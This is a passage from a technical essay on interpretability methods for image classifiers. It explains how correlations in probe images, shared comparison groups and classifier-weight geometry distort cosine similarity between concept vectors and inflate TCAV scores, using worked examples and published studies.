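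*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* reports the opposite effect. When features were correlated in pairs, the networks represented the two features in each pair as perpendicular directions, while the angles between features from different pairs varied by chance. This fits the earlier finding of Elhage and colleagues that small networks tend to keep correlated features apart when they have the space. Together, the results suggest that correlations in the training data influence the directions of feature vectors, but that whether they produce overlap depends on the network's size, the penalty on its weights and the wider pattern of correlations. All of this newer evidence comes from small networks with known features, so it is still unclear how much of the overlap in a large image classifier arises this way.

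### What a balanced probe set can fix

If the network's own directions have a cosine of $c$, both sources contribute to the overlap between the estimated vectors. For mean-difference vectors with the same $d$ and directions of equal length, write $g=2d/(1+d^2)$ for the cosine that the probe set would produce alone. The combined cosine is

$$\cos(v_1,v_2)=\frac{g+c}{1+g\,c}$$

Suppose the network encodes stripes as (1, 0) and animals as (0.6, 0.8), so that $c=0.6$. With the 80 images of the running example, $g$ is 0.8 and the estimated vectors have a cosine of 0.95. If the analyst balances the set by keeping ten images from each cell of the table, $d$ and $g$ are both 0 and the cosine falls to 0.6. Balancing makes $v_1$ equal to $u_1$ and $v_2$ equal to $u_2$, but it does not change the angle between $u_1$ and $u_2$.

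Balance here means that animals make up the same share of the striped images as of the unstriped ones. The combinations don't need equal numbers of images. For example, a set of 40 zebras, 20 striped shirts, 20 horses and 10 mugs is balanced, because animals make up two-thirds of both the striped and the unstriped images. If discarding images is too wasteful, the analyst can weight them instead, or regress the activations on all the labels at once.

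Comparing images within a single class has a similar effect. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recommend this for concepts, such as watermarks, that are correlated with the class a model predicts. They warn that if the images come from several classes, the vector will mix the watermark with the features that define the class. In the running example, comparing the 30 zebras with the 10 horses gives (1, 0), which has no animal component. The method removes only what is constant within the class, so if the zebras stand on savannah and the horses in stables, the vector will still contain savannah.

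When two concepts have overlapping directions in a network, the cosine between their classifiers' weights can have the opposite sign to the cosine between the directions. With a balanced set and no noise, the output of the stripes classifier must not depend on whether animals are present, so its weights must be perpendicular to the animal direction. For the directions above, the weight vectors are (1, −0.75) for stripes and (0, 1.25) for animals, and their cosine is −0.6. A linear readout can still separate overlapping directions, as Prieto and colleagues found in a real network. No two months had perpendicular directions in that network, but a linear decoder recovered the months almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

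Some overlap can remain after balancing even when $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular. For example, a trained network might have a zebra detector, which the linear model represents as an extra direction $w$ that appears only when an image contains both stripes and an animal. In a balanced set, half of the striped images and half of the animal images show zebras, so the "striped" and "animal" vectors each contain $0.5w$. If $w$ is as long as the other two directions and perpendicular to both, the cosine is 0.2. This overlap comes from the network's zebra direction, while the directions for stripes and animals remain perpendicular.

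Erogullari and colleagues compared the correlations between labels in the celebrity photographs with the cosines between the concept vectors, and groups such as "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" stood out in both. Leakage from the probe set would produce this pattern, but the network had also trained on those photographs, so training may also have contributed. Leakage could also explain the red triangle results of Nicolson and colleagues, because their probe images changed along with the training images.

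A better experiment would be to train one network on images where red and triangle are independent and another on images where they are associated, then estimate the concept vectors in both networks from the same balanced probe set. A higher cosine between the red and triangle vectors in the second network would have to come from training. The experimenter should also check that each concept is still decodable from the layer. If the second network had stopped encoding triangles, as the shape networks may have done with icospheres, the "triangle" vector would mostly be noise, and a low cosine would not show whether the network represents the two concepts separately.

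### Concepts that never occur apart

Balancing needs images that contain one concept without the other. If there are none, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are equal in every image and the linear model becomes

$$a=a_0+t_1(u_1+u_2)+\varepsilon$$

Only the sum $u_1+u_2$ now affects the data, which is why a set of zebras and mugs gives (1, 1) for both labels. Every way of splitting that sum between stripes and animals predicts the same activations for every image in the set, so more images of the same kind can't show which split is right. If a method still returns two different vectors, the difference comes from an assumption, such as that the directions are perpendicular. Classifier weights have the same problem, because with $r=1$ the leaked share is 1 for any nonzero amount of noise.

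Two concepts' directions can be separated even if only one of the concepts occurs without the other. Suppose the set contains zebras, striped shirts and plain mugs, but no unstriped animals. Subtracting the mugs' activations from the shirts' gives the stripe direction, and subtracting the shirts' from the zebras' gives the animal direction. This relies on the linear model, because without an unstriped animal such as a horse, we can't tell a general animal direction from a zebra detector.

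When only a few images separate the two concepts, the result depends on those few. With 39 zebras, one shirt, one horse and 39 mugs, $d$ is 0.95, and a balanced set has only four images. This scarcity probably explains why the icosphere failed at lower correlations when there was less training data. If each shape appears in about half of the scenes, a correlation of 0.9 leaves only about 500 scenes in 10,000 with just one of the two shapes, and about 100 if only a fifth of the data is kept. Heidemann and colleagues suspect the same cause. They found that giving scenes with only one of the two shapes more weight in training raised accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94.

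Ordinary photographs often can't supply the missing combinations. Of the 903 possible pairs of traffic-sign concepts, only 18 occurred in all four combinations in the test images. An octagonal shape and the word "stop" occur together because the law requires it, so more pictures of German roads would not show one without the other. The analyst would have to make those images by erasing the word from an octagonal sign or printing it on a round one.

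## What cosine similarity between concept vectors can and cannot show

Cosine similarity is the usual test for entanglement because it is quick to compute from two estimated concept vectors, but it is easy to misread. The analyst usually doesn't know how much of the overlap comes from the network's own directions and how much from the probe set. A cosine of 0.3 may mean a strong overlap if the vectors vary a lot from one run to the next, and the choice of comparison images alone can produce a cosine of 0.5.

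### The similarity matrix and its reference values

Nicolson and colleagues compare concepts within one layer at a time. For each concept they train 30 vectors, all from the same pictures of the concept but each with a different set of random images for comparison. For every two concepts they then average the cosines between the vectors of one and the vectors of the other, leaving out pairs that share a random set:

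$$M_{12}=\frac{1}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r\neq r'}\cos\big(v_1^{(r)},v_2^{(r')}\big)$$

With $R=30$ vectors per concept, each average covers 870 cosines. The averages for all pairs of concepts form a similarity matrix, a square table with one row and one column per concept.

Pairs of concept vectors that share a set of random images would inflate the average cosine similarity. Any 50 random images differ by chance from random images in general, and this sampling error shifts both vectors in the same direction. If the error has the same length as each concept's own direction and is perpendicular to both, two perpendicular concepts have a cosine of 0.5 when they share the random images and 0 when they don't.

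The diagonal of the matrix holds each concept's similarity with itself, averaged over the same kind of pairs. This is the upper reference, because two names for the same set of pictures would score no higher. Call the self-similarities of two concepts $q_1$ and $q_2$. If the errors of different random sets are independent, the measured average is approximately

$$M_{12}\approx\sqrt{q_1q_2}\;\cos(v_1,v_2)$$

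where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the vectors that unlimited random images would give. Suppose that these have a cosine of 0.8 and that both concepts have a self-similarity of 0.5. The matrix then shows 0.4. By the scaling that Wenkmann and Garreau found, doubling the number of random images raises the self-similarities to 0.67 and the entry to 0.53. The concepts are no more entangled than before, and dividing by the self-similarity gives 0.8 both times.

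The diagonal values somewhat overstate how similar vectors for the same concept are, because all 30 vectors for a concept use the same pictures of it. A new collection of striped photographs might give a noticeably different vector. Splitting the striped photographs in half and comparing vectors from different halves would give a stricter upper reference.

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from image generators, uses a similar measure for single activations. It collects 50 activations per concept and counts how many of the target concept's activations are close to an activation of a neighbouring concept. Two activations are close if the distance between them, defined as one minus their cosine similarity, is within the median distance between the target's own activations. The threshold is therefore larger for concepts whose activations are more spread out.

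For a lower reference, the analyst can train vectors to separate one set of random images from another. Directions drawn at random are a poor substitute because their cosines vary too little. In a layer with 100,352 numbers, those cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.003, so almost any two real concept vectors would appear related by comparison. Activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the cosines between vectors trained on random images are more widely spread. Each pair of these vectors needs four separate random sets, because two vectors that share a comparison set have an expected cosine of 0.5 even though neither represents a concept.

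### One score per concept

A matrix for 40 concepts has 780 different pairs, so Erogullari and colleagues summarise each concept in one number. For a set of $n$ concepts, the orthogonality score of concept $i$ is

$$O_i=1-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\big|\cos(v_i,v_j)\big|$$

A vector scores 1 if it is perpendicular to all the others and 0 if all the others lie along the same line as it. Erogullari and colleagues average this score over all concepts to track the progress of a training procedure that pushes the vectors apart.

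Averaging can hide a severe overlap. In the running example of 80 images, the "striped" and "animal" vectors have a cosine of 0.8, so each has an orthogonality score of 0.2. If the analyst adds 38 concepts whose vectors are perpendicular to these two and to one another, both scores rise to 0.98, although the cosine between "striped" and "animal" is still 0.8. A concept with a cosine of 0.02 to each of 39 others would also score 0.98. The score therefore depends on which concepts the analyst includes, so scores from studies with different concept lists can't be compared directly. Reporting each concept's largest absolute cosine, and naming the other concept, would avoid the problem.

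The absolute value also discards the sign. In the celebrity photographs, "mustache" is aligned with "beard" and opposed to "makeup", and both relations lower its score. The difference matters in image editing, because moving the activation along the "mustache" vector would tend to add a beard and remove makeup.

### What the measured matrices show

The best-known result comes from the three versions of Elements, in which the cosine between "red" and "triangle" rose from no positive association to nearly the similarity of a concept with itself. The design of the probe images explains much of this rise. Every picture for "red" contains four red shapes, and every picture for "triangle" contains four triangles. When red and triangle never occur apart, both probe sets consist of pictures of four red triangles, so the two vectors had to be nearly the same, whatever the network had learned. The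 result confirms that the similarity matrix can detect complete co-occurrence.

The small association in the version where only triangles can be red is more surprising, because the pictures for "red" still contain only triangles, although the pictures for "triangle" now include other colours. If the network gives each colour and shape its own perpendicular direction and all allowed combinations are equally common, mean-difference vectors for "red" and "triangle" would have a cosine of 0.82. Under the same assumptions, least-squares classifier weights would have a cosine of 0 without noise, because the classifier can correct for the co-occurrence. Nicolson and colleagues used classifiers, which probably explains part of the low value. An analyst who used mean-difference vectors on the same network and images might have reported strong entanglement.

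Erogullari and colleagues computed mean-difference vectors for the 40 labelled attributes of the celebrity photographs in CelebA, using activations from the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 network trained to recognise blond hair. They compared the matrix of cosines between these vectors with the matrix of label correlations. Both matrices contain two large blocks, one of attributes associated with women and one of attributes associated with men. Leakage from the probe set could explain the match, and some entries would be the same for any network. A "beard" vector computed from the same photographs would be the exact negative of the vector for the existing "no beard" label, with a cosine of −1.

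For photographs of everyday scenes, Nicolson and colleagues computed a similarity matrix from ResNet-50, a classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. The patterns were less clear than in Elements but made intuitive sense. For example, the closest concepts to "field" were "grass" and "earth". This agreement is weak evidence about the network, because photographs of fields contain grass and earth. Looking at the probe images is more informative, and is how the researchers found the paths beside their hedges.

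The fourth matrix, from skin-lesion images in the derm7pt collection, shows how much the comparison set matters. Random comparison images had produced inaccurate classifiers for the clinical signs, so Nicolson and colleagues also tried images that dermatologists had labelled as lacking the sign. With these "absent" images, the vector for "regular vascular structures" had a zero or negative cosine with every concept except "irregular vascular structures", where it was 0.11 (an angle of about 84 degrees). A cosine of 0.11 would be negligible for vectors with a self-similarity of 0.9, but more than half of the maximum for vectors with a self-similarity of 0.2.

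Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the vectors do not represent the concepts in their labels, and they would not trust TCAV scores from either set of clinical vectors. A more charitable explanation for the overlap is that "regular" and "irregular" both describe visible vessels, while the comparison images show none, so both vectors should contain a component for the presence of vessels. Each vector could then accurately capture the difference between its vessel type and no visible vessels, although nobody intended to test that contrast. Sampling error in the shared "absent" images could also have contributed to the overlap. Giving each concept its own half of those images would remove the shared sampling error, but not any component for the presence of vessels.

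### Overlap from the comparison group

The derm7pt result is an instance of a general problem. Suppose an analyst compares striped shirts with mugs to get a "striped" vector, and horses with the same mugs to get an "animal" vector. In the two-number layer, mugs give (0, 0) and the vectors are perpendicular. But real mugs have features of their own, such as handles. Add a third number for these, so that the average activations are $m_s=(1,0,0)$ for shirts, $m_h=(0,1,0)$ for horses and $m_m=(0,0,1)$ for mugs. These averages are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and they are at right angles to one another. The concept vectors nevertheless overlap:

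$$\cos(m_s-m_m,\;m_h-m_m)=\frac{m_m\cdot m_m}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt2}=\frac12$$

The shirts and horses have nothing in common in this layer. The cosine of 0.5 comes entirely from subtracting the same mugs twice.

The geometry is simple. The three averages are equally far apart, so they form an equilateral triangle, and each of its corners has an angle of 60 degrees. More generally, if the comparison group is at distance $D$ from both concept groups, and these are at distance $b$ from each other, the cosine is

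$$\cos(v_1,v_2)=1-\frac{b^2}{2D^2}$$

If the comparison group is exactly halfway between two concept groups, the cosine between their concept vectors is −1. If it is twice as far from each concept group as the two groups are from each other, the cosine is 0.875. Comparison images that are unlike all the photographs, such as blank frames or line drawings, may therefore make all the concepts look similar to one another.

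A varied comparison set reduces this problem, because the average of many kinds of images lies in their midst. When the comparison set consists of the other concepts in the study, however, it introduces a negative bias. Take $K$ equally common groups with orthonormal averages $m_1,\dots,m_K$, where each image belongs to only one group. The vector for a group against all the rest points along $m_i-\bar m$, where $\bar m$ is the average of all $K$. For two groups,

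$$(m_i-\bar m)\cdot(m_j-\bar m)=-\frac1K,\qquad \|m_i-\bar m\|^2=1-\frac1K$$

and dividing gives the cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ that appeared earlier for the colours in Elements. In the standard version of that data set, it also gives −0.25 for the five shapes and −0.5 for the three textures, and Nicolson and colleagues report that the average cosine within each group does roughly follow the number of concepts in it.

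The average cosine can be negative even if the group averages are not perpendicular. Because each group is compared with all the others, the $K$ vectors $m_i-\bar m$ always add up to zero. If they are equally long, the average cosine between them must be $-1/(K-1)$, however the network arranges the groups. If all colours share a strong component for "colourful", subtracting the average of the other colours removes it, so the matrix does not show that the network's representations of the colours overlap.

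Nicolson and colleagues doubt that such groupings will occur in natural images, where concepts rarely divide so neatly. But an analyst can create them by choosing the comparison images. *ConEx* (2026), a method for highlighting the image regions that matter to a prediction, cuts images into regions that each show one concept. For each concept, it then subtracts the mean activation of the other concepts' regions from the mean activation of that concept's regions. With five concepts, equal numbers of regions and vectors of equal length, the average cosine between two concepts' vectors would be −0.25. A cosine of 0 would then be above average, and an analyst who treated 0 as neutral would miss this.

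### Overlap that classifier weights hide

Erogullari and colleagues interpret a cosine near 0 as a sign of "orthogonality and independence". The estimated vectors are nearly orthogonal in that case, but the network's directions for the concepts may still overlap. A skewed probe set can cancel this overlap in the estimates, as in the earlier example with few zebras. If the estimated vectors are classifier weights, the overlap can disappear even when the probe set is balanced.

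Suppose that two concepts move the activation along directions $u_1$ and $u_2$, each of length 1, with a cosine of $c$. If there is no noise, the weight vector $w_1$ for concept 1 has to respond to $u_1$ and ignore $u_2$, so $w_1\cdot u_1=1$ and $w_1\cdot u_2=0$. The same holds for $w_2$ with the concepts exchanged. For the shortest weight vectors that satisfy these conditions, the table of dot products is the inverse of the table for the directions:

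$$\begin{pmatrix}w_1\cdot w_1 & w_1\cdot w_2\\ w_2\cdot w_1 & w_2\cdot w_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&c\\c&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\frac{1}{1-c^2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-c\\-c&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The cosine between the weight vectors is therefore $-c$. Each classifier subtracts the part of its direction that it shares with the other concept, which increases the angle between the weight vectors. For the earlier pair of directions with a cosine of 0.6, the weight vectors have a cosine of −0.6.

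Noise weakens the correction. Let $s$ again be the noise variance divided by the concept variance, with equal noise in every direction. For a least-squares classifier and a balanced probe set, the cosine is

$$\cos(w_1,w_2)=\frac{\lambda_+-\lambda_-}{\lambda_++\lambda_-},\qquad \lambda_\pm=\frac{1\pm c}{(1\pm c+s)^2}$$

For the same two directions, with a cosine of 0.6, this gives:

| Noise-to-concept variance ratio $s$ | Cosine of the classifier-weight vectors |
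|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 |
| 0.1 | −0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.42 |
| Noise dominates | 0.60 |

At $s=0.8$ the weight vectors are perpendicular, although the network's directions are only 53 degrees apart. In general, the cosine passes through zero at $s=\sqrt{1-c^2}$. So a low or negative cosine between classifier weights doesn't prove that the network encodes the concepts separately.

This matters for the published matrices because Nicolson and colleagues concentrated on classifiers with at least 90% accuracy on held-out images. High accuracy usually means little noise along the classifier's direction, and the correction is strongest when that noise is low. Real noise is not equal in all directions, so an analyst can't use the table to correct the published values, but can estimate mean-difference vectors from the same balanced images. If the cosine between these vectors is clearly positive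 and the cosine between the classifier weights is negative, the network's directions probably overlap. If both cosines are near zero, separate encoding is much more plausible.

### One cosine, several sources

A high cosine is no easier to interpret. In each of the following cases, the mean-difference vectors for "striped" and "animal" have a cosine of 0.8:

| Source of the overlap | Set-up | Cosine after correcting the probe images |
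|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence in the probe set | Perpendicular directions; animals in 75% of striped images and 25% of the others | 0 |
| The network's directions | Directions with a cosine of 0.8; balanced probe set | 0.8 |
| Both | Directions with a cosine of 0.5; a difference of 27 percentage points in the share of animals | 0.5 |
| The comparison group | Perpendicular directions; bright shirts and bright horses, each against dark mugs | 0 |

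In the last row, brightness moves the activation twice as far as either concept does, so the vectors are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). Replacing the dark mugs with bright ones changes the third number in both vectors to 0. In the other rows, the correction is to give striped and unstriped images the same share of animals.

The measured cosine is 0.8 in all four cases. Changing the probe images can distinguish them, as the last column shows, but more decimal places or training runs can't. When balanced images of every kind are hard to find, the analyst can recompute the cosine within a single class, as Delzer and Bender recommend for watermarks.

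An overlap that remains after the correction could still come from an unlabelled concept, because the correction accounts only for concepts the analyst has labelled. If grass is more common in both the striped images and the animal images, both vectors partly encode grass, even when the set is perfectly balanced for stripes and animals.

### Ranking and label correlations as further checks

A direct way to check for leakage is to test how well the vector for one concept ranks images by the other. Nicolson and colleagues did this for Elements using the dot products between vectors and activations. When red and triangle were independent, the "red" vector gave triangles about the same dot products as random images, and the "triangle" vector did the same for red shapes. In the two versions where the concepts were associated, random images had lower dot products than images of either concept,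 with both vectors. This shift appeared even where the cosine between the vectors was small.

But the co-occurrence in the test images also affects this test. In the 80 images of the running example, the vector (1, 0.5) ranks animals with an AUROC of 0.94, but even the clean vector (1, 0) reaches 0.75. Testing only on striped images again removes this effect. Real activations are noisy, so the restricted AUROC for a leaky vector will usually fall between 0.5 and 1, depending on how strongly each concept moves the activation. For Elements, the equivalent test would apply the "red" vector only to green and blue shapes and check whether triangles score higher. This works when only triangles can be red, but if every triangle is red, there are no green or blue triangles to test.

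The ranking test can also show that a negative cosine is harmless. In the network with overlapping directions, the weight vector (1, −0.75) scores 0.5 for animals on balanced images, so it detects stripes without responding to animals. The mean-difference vector (1, 0) scores 0.75 for animals, even though it correctly describes how stripes move the activation.

The other check is to compare the cosines with the label correlations in the probe images. The two should generally differ, even if the network represents each concept separately. If the network's concept directions are perpendicular and equally long, and all concepts are equally common, the expected cosine between two mean-difference vectors is the cosine between the two concepts' rows in the table of label correlations. For example, if the correlation between stripes and animals is 0.5, the rows are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and the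 expected cosine is 0.8.

With three or more concepts, the vectors for two uncorrelated concepts can overlap. Suppose stripes and grass each have a correlation of 0.5 with animals and none with each other. With the concepts ordered as stripes, animals, grass, the correlation matrix has the row (1, 0.5, 0) for stripes and (0, 0.5, 1) for grass. The cosine between these rows is 0.2 because both have a nonzero entry for animals. A block in a cosine matrix can therefore be larger and more uniform than the block of correlations that produced it.

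The cosine between two concept vectors can be much higher than the correlation between their labels, as the synthetic bird images of Erogullari and colleagues illustrate. In these images, 70% of the birds with a given beak have one particular tail, and the rest are split equally between two other tails. If the four beaks are equally common, the first beak and its usual tail have a label correlation of about 0.53. Even if the network encoded every part along its own perpendicular direction, the mean-difference vectors for this beak and tail would have a cosine of about 0.83. The labels alone could therefore account for a measured cosine of 0.8, but an analyst who compared it with 0.53 might conclude that the network encodes the two parts in overlapping directions.

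The correlations must come from the images used to estimate the vectors, since these can differ greatly from the training images. In a second test on skin-cancer images, Rane and colleagues used a timestamp that was absent from all training images. As they raised its correlation with the microscope lens from 0.32 to 0.95, the linear probe's score for the timestamp rose with it.

If a cosine is well above the value expected from the labels, even after dividing by the self-similarities, the network's directions for the two concepts may overlap. The excess could also come from an unlabelled concept, or from one concept moving the activation much further than another, since the calculation assumes all directions are equally long. A vector from matched images, such as striped and plain shirts photographed against the same backgrounds, would help distinguish these explanations.

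## How one concept gets credit for another

In the running example of 80 images, the mean-difference vector for "striped" is (1, 0.5), because animals are more common among the striped images. The animal-only model's sensitivity to "striped" is therefore 0.5 for every zebra photograph, and the TCAV score is 1. An analyst would conclude that stripes raise the zebra output in every image, although the model does not use stripes.

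### How a small leak becomes a full score

Let $s_1=\nabla h_k\cdot u_1$ and $s_2=\nabla h_k\cdot u_2$ be the model's sensitivities to the network's own directions for the two concepts. Since the estimated vector is $u_1+d\,u_2$, the measured sensitivity is

$$S_1 = s_1 + d\,s_2$$

If the model does not use concept 1, then $s_1$ is 0 and the measured sensitivity has the same sign as $s_2$ for any positive $d$. The unused concept therefore gets the same TCAV score as the concept it occurs with. If 80% of the zebra photographs have positive sensitivity to "animal", "striped" also scores 0.8, whether $d$ is 0.5 or 0.005. This holds even if the network is non-linear after the layer.

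Suppose 21 of the 40 striped images and 19 of the 40 unstriped ones show an animal. The leak and the animal-only model's sensitivity to "striped" are then both 0.05, but the score is still 1. The cosine between the "striped" and "animal" vectors is only 0.10, which few analysts would worry about.

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV* that when nothing non-linear follows a layer, the score depends only on the sign of the dot product of the output weights and the concept vector. This lets them save computation at the layer before the output by replacing a gradient for every image with one dot product. They recommend this layer's score as a substitute for those of the last few layers because the scores mostly agree, but it does not measure the size of a leak.

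In practice, a model's sensitivity to an irrelevant concept is rarely exactly zero. It may be slightly positive for some images and slightly negative for others, which can partly hide a small leak. The last column of this table assumes that the true sensitivity to stripes varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the sensitivity to animals is 1:

| Leak $d$ | Average sensitivity to "striped" | Score if the true sensitivity is exactly 0 | Score if it varies around 0 |
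|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |

Reporting the average sensitivity along with the score would show that the effect in the second row is small. It would not expose a large leak, because a sensitivity of 0.5 could also come from a clean vector and a model that really uses stripes with a weight of 0.5.

### Why the test against random vectors does not catch the error

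In the usual significance test, the analyst draws new random comparison images for each run but keeps the same striped photographs. Suppose a quarter of the images in the random pool show animals and none are striped. A draw of 40 contains 10 animal images on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7, while 30 of the 40 striped photographs show animals. A draw would need at least 30 animal images to remove the leak, which practically never happens, so the animal-only model scores 1 in every run. Vectors made from two random sets have a positive animal component about as often as a negative one, so their scores average close to 0.5. The difference between the striped and random scores is therefore highly significant.

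Adding random images makes the test more likely to confirm a small leak. If animals appear in 30% of the striped photographs and 25% of the pool, about 70% of runs give a score of 1 with 40 random images per run, and 99% do with 400. A leak also removes the instability that Wenkmann and Garreau found where the true sensitivity is zero, so a steady score can be a sign of a biased vector. For the same reason, the steadier scores that Aslam and colleagues report for mean-difference vectors do not show that the vectors are correct.

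A better control would have the same imbalance as the probe set but no stripes. For example, the analyst could compare 30 horses and 10 mugs with 10 horses and 30 mugs, which gives the vector (0, 0.5). The animal-only model has a sensitivity of 0.5 to both "striped" and this control. The sum model has a sensitivity of 1.5 to "striped" and 0.5 to the control. Subtracting the control gives the correct values, 0 and 1. The TCAV scores are 1 in all four cases, so they don't reflect the difference.

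Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, built a similar control for 148 kinds of object in photographs. They trained an ordinary classifier for each concept, such as "horse". Then they collected 50 images without horses that it had wrongly labelled as horses, and trained a second classifier to separate these from other images without horses. On average, the second classifiers recognised the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for chance. The cosine similarity between a concept's two vectors averaged 0.62.

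Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the ordinary classifiers' accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The accuracy figures support this conclusion, although some of the shared features may belong to the concept. For example, a cow mistaken for a horse has legs and fur, as a horse does. The cosine between the two classifiers' vectors is weaker evidence, because both classifiers used the same comparison images, which alone can produce substantial overlap. The first classifier also chose the examples for the second, which would tend to make the vectors similar. Still, comparing a concept's sensitivity with that of its false-positive vector would be a more demanding test than comparing it with random vectors.

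### Apparent negative influence

A negative correlation can make an irrelevant concept appear to make a class less likely. Suppose only 10 of the 40 striped images show animals, while 30 of the 40 unstriped ones do. The "striped" vector is then (1, −0.5), and the animal-only model's sensitivity is −0.5 for every zebra photograph. The score is 0, which an analyst would interpret as evidence that stripes make "zebra" less likely.

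The leak can also give a real influence the wrong sign. If an animal moves the activation four times as far as stripes do, the vector from these images is (1, −2). The sum model's sensitivity to "striped" is then −1, even though adding stripes to an image raises the model's output.

This affects attempts to use known correlations in place of ground truth. About 99.35% of the blonde people in the CelebA photographs wear no necktie. Aslam and colleagues argue that a network trained to predict hair colour may learn this as a shortcut, so "necktie" should have a low score for the class "blonde". They use this to check whether a vector has the right direction. But the same correlation puts a negative amount of blonde hair into the "necktie" vector. If 15% of the faces are blonde and 7% wear a necktie, $d$ is about −0.15. With this vector, "necktie" would score near 0 even for a network that uses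 only hair colour, so a leaky vector could do better on the check than a clean one.

### Red and the striped triangles

The high score for "red" in the Elements class "striped triangles" may be a case of such misattribution. Nicolson and colleagues compared two networks. In the network trained on all combinations of colour and shape, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores in several layers. In the network trained on images where only triangles could be red, "red" also scored highly. The cosine between the "red" and "triangle" vectors was small in the second network, so the result is consistent with TCAV turning a small overlap between vectors into a high score.

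Nicolson and colleagues blame the overlap between the vectors, because the network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images with a striped triangle. Their explanation is plausible, but a network can use red and still classify every image correctly.

For example, suppose a network's class output starts at −2, goes up by 4 if the image contains a striped triangle, and goes up by 1 if anything is red. The network reports the class when the output is positive. The output is 2 for a green striped triangle, 3 for a red striped one and −1 for a solid red one. The network therefore classifies all three correctly, even though red raises the output by 1 whenever it is present.

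Training on the linked version could encourage a network to do this. If textures are equally common and the other colours are spread evenly over the shapes, a third of red objects are striped triangles, compared with a twelfth of objects in other colours. Without the link, the share is a twelfth for both. Red is therefore useful evidence that an object is a striped triangle in the linked version, although it becomes redundant once the network can reliably recognise stripes and triangles.

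The 2,374 images also exclude those where a mistake is most likely, which are images that contain only solid or spotted red triangles. A network that relied too much on red would tend to report striped triangles in them. Such errors were probably rare, because Nicolson and colleagues trained each network until its training accuracy exceeded 99.99%. But even if a network made no errors, red could still affect its output.

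The comparison between the two networks has the same weakness as the comparison of their cosines, because the probe images changed along with the training images. The high score could therefore come from the probe images, from overlapping directions in the network, or from the network's actual use of red.

Two further tests would help separate these explanations. The first estimates "red" in both networks by comparing red triangles with green and blue ones, which both versions allow. If the score in the linked network falls to the level of random vectors, the original probe images were probably responsible.

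The second test directly measures whether the network relies on red. The experimenter takes an image with a green striped triangle, redraws only that triangle in red, and records the change in the "striped triangles" output. Redrawing it in blue shows how much any change of colour matters. If red raises the output no more than blue does, the high score for "red" was an error. If red consistently raises it more, the network uses red even though its accuracy is perfect. Elements takes about four milliseconds to generate an image, so generating the images for a thousand such comparisons would take seconds.

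### A lens that was absent from training

In an August 2026 preprint, Rane and colleagues designed their skin-cancer experiment so that the correct importance of the artificial lens they inserted into images would be zero. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images, after removing the 795 that showed a real microscope lens. Their nine audit sets had the artificial lens in 10% to 90% of the melanoma images, which gave the correlations from 0.30 to 0.94.

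The timestamp was also absent from all training images. To test it, they audited a classifier trained with the lens in 40% of its melanoma images, and added the timestamp to a growing share of the audit images that already had the lens.

They scored four methods on the last two layers. For each linear probe, they used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far the probe's agreement with the labels exceeds chance. For both kinds of concept vector, they converted the TCAV score $q$ into an importance:

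$$I=\frac{|q-0.5|}{0.5}$$

The fourth method, the researchers' own ICON, divides a layer's variance among all the concepts and the diagnosis together. Finally, the researchers divided each score by its method's total for nine artifacts and nine diagnoses, so if all 18 were equally important, each would receive 5.6%.

| Method | Lens, in the classifier trained without it | Timestamp, in the classifier trained with the lens |
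|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Rises with the correlation, to as much as 12% | Rises with the correlation |
| Classifier-weight vector | High, without a steady trend | Between 0.5% and 11% |
| Mean-difference vector | High, without a steady trend | About 9% |
| ICON | Below 1% | Below 1% |

The correlation between melanoma and the lens explains the linear probe's result. Suppose a sixth of the images show melanoma, and a probe detects melanoma perfectly but uses no features of the lens. Used as a lens detector, it would have a kappa of 0.16 in the first audit set and 0.94 in the last. Real probes make errors, but the better melanoma predicts the lens, the more a lens probe can improve by using features of melanoma.

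The design of the audit sets may explain why the scores from the concept vectors were already high at a correlation of 0.30. All images with the lens showed melanoma, so $d$ for melanoma in the "lens" vector was large from the start. For two yes-or-no labels, the squared correlation equals $d$ times the corresponding difference in the other direction, which here is the share of melanoma images with the lens. That share was 0.1 in the first audit set and 0.9 in the last, so $d$ rose only from about $0.30^2/0.1=0.9$ to $0.94^2/0.9\approx0.98$. The leak into a mean-difference vector therefore hardly changed, although the correlation tripled. Delzer and Bender warn of this mixing for watermarks. Every image with a timestamp also had the lens and showed melanoma, so the "timestamp" vector should contain nearly all of both the lens and the melanoma directions.

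The scoring rule adds to the problem because it measures how consistent the sign of the sensitivity is, rather than how large the effect is. It treats a TCAV score of 0.5 as no effect and gives the maximum importance of 1 to a score of either 0 or 1. In the animal-only model, "striped" scores 0 along the clean vector, because a sensitivity of zero is not positive, and 1 along the leaky vector, so its importance is 1 both times. If every image has the same gradient, any single vector gets an importance of 1, and all 18 variables would share the total equally. The published shares are not equal, so a non-linear step or averaging over several vectors must have made some difference.

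### Must an absent artifact have no effect?

Rane and colleagues treat the lens's true importance in the last two layers as zero because they reason that the first classifier cannot have learned to rely on the lens. The classifier can't have learned that lenses predict melanoma, but a network can respond to something that was absent from its training data. An inserted lens adds edges and may cover part of the skin, and filters learned from other images may respond to both changes. If adding the lens changes the melanoma output, the classifier relies on the lens in the sense used here, even though it has not learned a shortcut.

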